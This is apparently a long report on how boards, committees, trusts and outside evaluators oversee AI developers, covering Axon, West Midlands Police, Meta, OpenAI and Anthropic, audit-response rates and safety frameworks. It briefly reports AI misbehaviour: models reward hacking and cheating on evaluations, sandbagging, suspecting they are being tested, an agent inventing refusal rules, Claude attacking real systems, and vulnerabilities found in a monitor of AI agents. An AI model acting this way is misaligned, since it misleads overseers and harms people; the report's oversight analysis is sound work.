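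After the mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a very different plan on 2 June, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming live video. Board members had pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement. They criticised the plan publicly, but Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead. Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was pausing the project.

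The resignations came before the pause. In his statement announcing it, quoted in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he already knew about them. The resignations probably contributed to his decision, but Smith attributed it to the wider discussion that followed the announcement of the drone, and nobody can separate the two influences. The formal vote, the private pleas and several days of public criticism had not stopped Axon. Axon also described the halt as a pause, which is weaker than a cancellation.

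Members can resign together only once, so mass resignation is a poor substitute for a veto. Only eight people had voted against the original trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objects to the surveillance and also complains that Axon bypassed its commitment to consult the board. Members could verify the second complaint better than any auditor because they knew whether Axon had consulted them. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later led the work on the AI Assurance Levels.

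### A police ethics committee that publishes its papers

In the West Midlands of England, an elected Police and Crime Commissioner oversees the local police force. The commissioner's office set up a data ethics committee in 2019 to review the AI tools that the force's Data Analytics Lab was developing. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of academics, lay members and people from policing and industry that meets every three months. It has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead. The meetings are private, but the commissioner's office publishes most of the papers and minutes. A tracker lists each project brought to the committee, with members' questions and recommendations.

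The committee has sometimes challenged a tool on technical grounds. When the lab presented a model for assessing risk in stalking and harassment cases, members worried that it might produce many false alarms and missed cases. They also thought people might see it as predictive policing. They asked the developers to work on the model further and bring it back.

This intervention was useful because it came while the developers could still change the model. But members could only identify the risk of error. Measuring it would have required the police records and someone with time to analyse them, both of which the lab had.

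The committee also depends on what developers choose to report. One of its projects came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a scheme founded by eight police forces and the National Crime Agency to analyse their combined data. A briefing published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019) described the scheme's model for predicting serious violence as "nearly ready for operationalisation". Because the briefing is public, anyone can compare this claim with what the developers reported later. The project's written replies to the committee, also public (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020), allow the same comparison. In them, the project team accepted that it needed a strategy for consulting the public, especially about the violence model, but expected this to wait until the pandemic eased.

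The committee continued some of its work after tools were in use. An evaluation published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) covers two systems that divide the region into grid squares and forecast knife crime and serious violence in each over the next four weeks. Intelligence staff use the forecasts to recommend where a police taskforce should go, and senior officers decide each month. Developers had presented both systems to the committee at several stages, and the evaluation has a section on the committee's advice. But the lab carried out the evaluation itself, so the committee was again reading the developers' account.

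Oswald and colleagues conclude from 26 interviews and the committee's documents that a committee like this can make police AI more valid and more responsible. They attach several conditions, including that members have time to understand the technical work and that operational officers explain how they will use a tool's output. Marion Oswald, the lead author, has chaired the committee since it began, so the favourable verdict is not independent. The conditions are more persuasive because they partly criticise a body she runs.

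Publication of the papers has continued. In December 2025, West Midlands Police answered a request for information about its AI projects by pointing to the published papers, and said it was using four machine-learning models.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the breast-cancer post

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, and Meta has to follow the board's rulings on them. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A machine-learning classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although the company's rules expressly allowed such images for breast cancer awareness. The picture included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese, but the software failed to recognise them.

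The user appealed to Facebook, as the company was then called, and later to the Board. Facebook restored the post in December, only after the Board had selected the case and well after the October awareness campaign had ended. The company admitted that it had learned of the mistake only through the Board's process.

In the case covered by the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because the company had reversed the removal and no longer disagreed with the user. The Board refused. Accepting the argument would have let Facebook avoid a ruling on any embarrassing case by reversing its decision at the last moment. Facebook also wanted the Board to consider only whether the removal was right, not whether a person or a machine had done it. The Board examined the automation anyway and criticised the company for relying on it without adequate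 human oversight.

The binding part of the decision concerned one post, which was already back online, so the recommendations mattered more. The Board asked Facebook to get better at detecting text on images, tell users when software had removed their posts, let them appeal to a person in certain cases, and publish more about its use of automation.

In July 2021, Meta improved Instagram's detection of breast-cancer context. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in one 30-day period in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. This is unusually good evidence that a board's advice changed an AI system, though the figure comes from Meta and doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers allowed, or how many legitimate posts the software still removed.

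Meta continued to remove some breast-cancer posts by mistake. In May 2025, the Board decided 15 more such cases from Facebook and Instagram. Meta acknowledges in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it reconsidered these removals after the Board drew its attention to them. The 15 cases cannot show whether the error became rarer after 2021, because the Board chooses its cases and never hears from users who don't appeal.

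The Board found a fault in an AI system without testing the software or seeing inside it. It could do so because a user's complaint brought it the case, anyone could understand the picture, and a written rule determined the right answer. The outside investigators who tested chatbots on voting questions had a similar advantage.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began with little independence. When the company's board created it in 2024, the committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The company later removed Altman from the committee and made Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. According to OpenAI, company leaders now brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they have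 dealt with its concerns.

The committee gained importance in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change subject to a list of commitments. The committee can stop a release, and it now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

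Kolter has testified in court that the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring. The testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but the public does not know which models it delayed, why it delayed them or whether OpenAI fixed any problems. The committee might have found a fault that staff had missed, or it might have asked for time to read a report about a fault that staff had already found.

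The testimony predates the best-known delay, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have supported that decision, but according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's researchers raised the security concerns behind it.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Even the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood those warnings, so a committee that relies on briefings from company leaders would probably have known no more.

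Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be supervising decisions they helped make. Two recent appointees to both boards run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The group also complains that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell where the committee's authority ends.

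In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He will attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which reduces the overlap between the boards. The committee now has two AI researchers, so it should be better at questioning briefings, but neither of them can read thousands of transcripts in their spare time.

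### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under Anthropic's original design for its Trust, five trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. According to Anthropic, sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors became a majority in 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

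By early October, the Trust's directors no longer held that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the four seats the Trust fills was empty. The Trust had chosen three of the remaining six directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three. The chief executive breaks ties under the company's rules, so until someone filled the seat, the Trust's directors could lose a vote even if they all agreed.

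The Trust was also short of members. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, though there is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient. After Stubbs joined in October, the trustees were an astrophysicist, a global health executive, the head of a security think tank and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. They have plenty of experience running institutions, but none is known for research on AI safety.

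The Trust's other powers are harder to assess. It receives advance notice of certain important actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, it can also block major decisions, under terms Anthropic has not published. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic must consult the trustees before releasing a model.

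Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, made public in late October, shows that its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which he describes as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

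The public record up to late 2026 supports that description, as it contains no case in which the Trust found a fault in a Claude model or stopped a release. Searches by Anthropic's staff uncovered the four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems. The trustees may have influenced decisions in private, and they contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Choosing good directors may also prevent failures, though nobody could count them.

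In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says a harder test of Anthropic's public purpose would be a safety measure that costs the company a lot of money. Experts quoted in the article also think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Trustees who want to hold the company to its purpose would first have to agree on what counts as failing it.

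### Powers and information compared

| Board | Who appoints members | What they may see | Must they be consulted? | Does their view bind? | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon set up the board | Products and plans, including unreleased ones | Axon had promised to, but did not in June 2022 | No | Yes |
| West Midlands committee | The commissioner's office appointed the chair | Developers' briefings and presentations | Unclear | No | Yes, most papers and minutes |
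| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose the other members | The post, the user's statement and the company's answers | No; it selects cases from appeals | Yes on posts, no on recommendations | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Briefings from company leaders | Yes, on major releases | Yes; it can stop a release | Unclear; the known delays come from court testimony |
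| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | Notice of certain actions; full terms are secret | On some actions; full terms are secret | It elects most directors and can block some decisions | It wrote a commentary in a company report |

The two bodies with the most power over AI developers have left the least public record of their work. Axon's board and the West Midlands committee could only advise, but outsiders can find out what they advised and often what followed. Some secrecy is reasonable when a board discusses an unreleased model, but it is harder to justify months later, when OpenAI could describe the two delays without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

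A board that can block a release does not need public support, but the public has to trust it to use that power well. An advisory board has to persuade the company or embarrass it, and a company that controls publication can prevent the embarrassment.

### What members can check for themselves

Boards are best suited to judging whether a use of AI is acceptable. Members of Axon's board did not need a working drone to decide that armed drones in schools were a bad idea. The refund retailer's board could likewise decide from a one-page description that no agent should refuse a claim above $500 without a person's involvement. Testing would not settle such questions, because the disagreement is about values as much as facts. But a board needs an accurate description, and Axon asked its board to approve a much smaller project than the one it announced.

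Boards can also check some promises. Axon's members knew at once that the company had not consulted them, and anyone can see whether a company has put a product on sale. But to check that a manager reads every large refund claim, the retailer's board would need the same log and interviews as an auditor. If OpenAI promises to run monitors on every hacking test, its committee would need someone to inspect the tests, because directors who rely on the chief executive's word learn only what the chief executive believes.

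A board usually can't detect technical faults unless it has its own staff and access to the system. The West Midlands members could suspect a high error rate but not measure it. The power to stop a release doesn't solve this, because members will approve a dangerous model if the briefing makes it look safe. Getting reports directly from external auditors, as envisaged in the White House accord, would help.

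The Oversight Board avoided the problem because users brought it their complaints. The retailer could cheaply do the same by letting customers appeal refused refunds to its board. Members would soon see real mistakes that no manager had selected, including cases where the agent had invented a rule. They would not see fraudulent claims that the agent had paid, because customers who receive a refund have no reason to appeal.

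To find those, the board would need the right to draw its own sample of decisions and enough money to hire someone to examine them. Auditing a frontier developer would cost more, but Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit is small compared with a valuation in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A committee with enough money could choose an auditor and commission its own audit before a release, instead of waiting for the company's leaders to brief it.

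## How often audit findings lead to a documented change

A board that commissions its own audit still depends on the company to fix what the auditor finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators. For 154 of them (86.0%), the company had made no specific and proportionate response public.

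### From 449 reports to 25 responses

The researchers collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had written about frontier models, and split them into separate findings. They classed a finding as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' published safety frameworks.

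| Stage of the count | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe the mitigation publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

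The researchers looked separately for effects on public policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

The study defines hazards using the companies' own frameworks, which makes the result harder for them to dismiss but also narrows its scope. Most frameworks cover only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A finding that a chatbot gives voters the wrong election date would probably not have counted as adverse, so the 86% doesn't describe how companies respond to everyday faults.

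### Why 86% is not the share that companies ignored

A company may fix a fault without announcing the fix, or announce it without naming the evaluator. The documented response rate is therefore the share of findings that companies acted on, multiplied by the share of those actions that they publicly credited to the evaluator. The study would show a rate of 14% if companies acted on 28% of the findings and credited half of those actions, or if they acted on every finding and credited about one in seven.

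Companies sometimes fix faults without announcing it. After *The Washington Post* tested chatbots' voter guides, OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT answers such requests. A change that outsiders can only infer would not meet the study's definition. A company may also avoid describing a new safeguard because the details could help attackers, or may think its own staff had already found the fault.

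Some findings may not have needed a mitigation, for example if the company had withdrawn the model or had good reason to think the test was flawed. The study does not count a published rebuttal as a response, though one would be useful to readers. Companies also had little time to address the latest findings, since the study appeared less than four months after the newest reports.

Other problems could mean that the count overstates how well companies respond to audit findings. A mitigation may be specific, public and credited but not work. IBM, for instance, reported a larger improvement in its face-analysis service than the Gender Shades follow-up measured. The study also starts from published findings, so it misses any that a company received privately and ignored.

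The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a serious weakness even if companies fix many faults in private, because customers and regulators can't rely on a repair they don't know about.

Repeating the original tests on current models would come closer to measuring actual repairs. If evaluators retested a random 60 of the 154 findings and half the faults were gone, they could estimate the share gone among all 154 to within about ten percentage points. They still wouldn't know whether the original findings had prompted the repairs, but that matters less to users than whether the fault is gone.

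### Who runs and funds the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Companies ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. These findings cover only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

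A count of evaluations doesn't measure how much each one found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One such test may be worth more than ten routine benchmark runs. System cards also omit work that outsiders publish on their own, some of which the Belfer Center study would have included.

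The concentrated funding still matters because several developers could lose an evaluator at once if one large funder withdrew. Shared funding also makes evaluators easier to attack as a group. Curi reports that critics have objected to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risks.

Evaluators paid by the developer they are evaluating have a more direct conflict of interest, similar to the one in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from having other significant business with frontier companies. The first rule would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but not an ordinary fee from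 a company that may hire the evaluator again.

Readers often can't tell whether such a conflict exists. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outsiders from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed different kinds of information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the developer had chosen and paid them. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so reporting may have improved since.

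### Promises too vague to check

An auditor who finds a fault can press a company harder if the company has promised to act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers were all from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% to 100%, with lower scores for promises that left the company free to do nothing.

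Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision among the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 51%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The wording of a commitment affects whether an auditor can report a breach. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. By August, the wording had become "we may notify". If xAI did not notify law enforcement in such a case, an auditor could report a breach of the first version but not of the second, which made notification optional.

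Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research. One version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the next referred only to "historical rates". An auditor could still measure the acceleration but would have no agreed figure to compare it with.

The refund retailer could do the same by changing "a manager must approve every refund above $500" to "a manager may review large refunds as appropriate". The payment log could then no longer show a violation.

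California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines may make companies keep their commitments, but they also give companies a reason to make fewer firm commitments.

All 12 companies' frameworks scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic has since made a more limited promise of this kind to its embedded evaluators. Several companies do promise audits. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, committed to a yearly external audit of its compliance. Anthropic committed to a review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would not have to judge whether the safeguards worked.

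These scores measure what companies' documents say, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that the researchers had scored, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally and explaining why at length. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

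Companies may also be limited in how precise they can make their promises. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it (Cotra 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). This is a good reason to leave some thresholds open, but not a reason to avoid committing to notify the police or to answer an evaluator's report within a month.

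### What companies say outside tests are for

The companies' own case for outside evaluation is fairly modest. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, describes three uses. Outsiders can confirm a company's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can try their own methods, which may expose risks the company's tests miss. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biology. The Forum says such assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes.

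The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that repeated tests often reveal errors in the original work. It also lists reasons for caution about outsiders' results: few organisations are qualified, their methods vary in quality, and a model's answers change from one run to the next. Reviewers who see only documents learn how a safeguard should work, but not how it performs in use. Companies partly control some of these problems, since the Forum also advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need.

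OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) goes into more detail about when a result is invalid. It asks evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing and to check for five problems:

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model exploits a shortcut in the task or its scoring | Too high |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high |
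| Refusals | The model declines to do the task | Too low |
| Broken problems | The task is impossible or the scoring is wrong | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Too low |

These problems can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After reviewers discounted runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours. A developer that acted before this review would have been responding partly to an error.

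But three of the five problems usually make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. A low token limit has the same effect. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI's guidance is therefore as much a reason to doubt reassuring findings as alarming ones.

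Even a valid result can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

The OpenAI and Forum documents give evaluators plenty of advice on producing results a company can use, but neither commits a company to reply to those results, even to say that it considers them wrong. If companies published such objections, outsiders could tell which of the 154 findings were disputed and which were neglected.

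On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, that bring them closer to its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends that the AI field adopt these sectors' formal procedures for getting access, responding to findings, and making, verifying and following up on repairs.

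The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its *Illustrative example of modernized inspection report*, about an invented firm, has a non-public section on weaknesses in the firm's quality control. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the board can publish such criticisms if the firm doesn't deal with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the weaknesses on time.

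This arrangement could suit AI, where publishing a weakness immediately may help attackers. A regulator could give the developer time to fix the weakness privately and, if the developer doesn't fix it, announce that without explaining how to exploit it.

Following up on audit findings doesn't guarantee that the published record is accurate. The PCAOB's August 2026 inspection reports showed large improvements at the four biggest accounting firms, which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvements astonishing and questions what they mean. Fewer recorded faults could reflect better audits or more lenient inspections.

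The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it addresses one to the transport secretary, the law requires the secretary to answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would require developers and governments to respond to audit findings, though they could still reject them. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes this kind of duty on large platforms.

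Two proposals would bring such duties to AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full findings to both the company and an oversight body, so that the oversight body could hold the company to fixing the problems. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators report publicly at least every three months and list the recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would name a senior employee to oversee its response, publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, and report on its progress. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the board or a similar body, and then to the government if that failed.

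These reports would make it easy to notice when a developer said nothing about a finding, but the developer would still be describing its own repairs. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep testing whether the repairs work. For the refund retailer, this would mean sending the agent the complaints it had handled wrongly, along with new ones of the same kind in case someone had corrected only the examples in the report.
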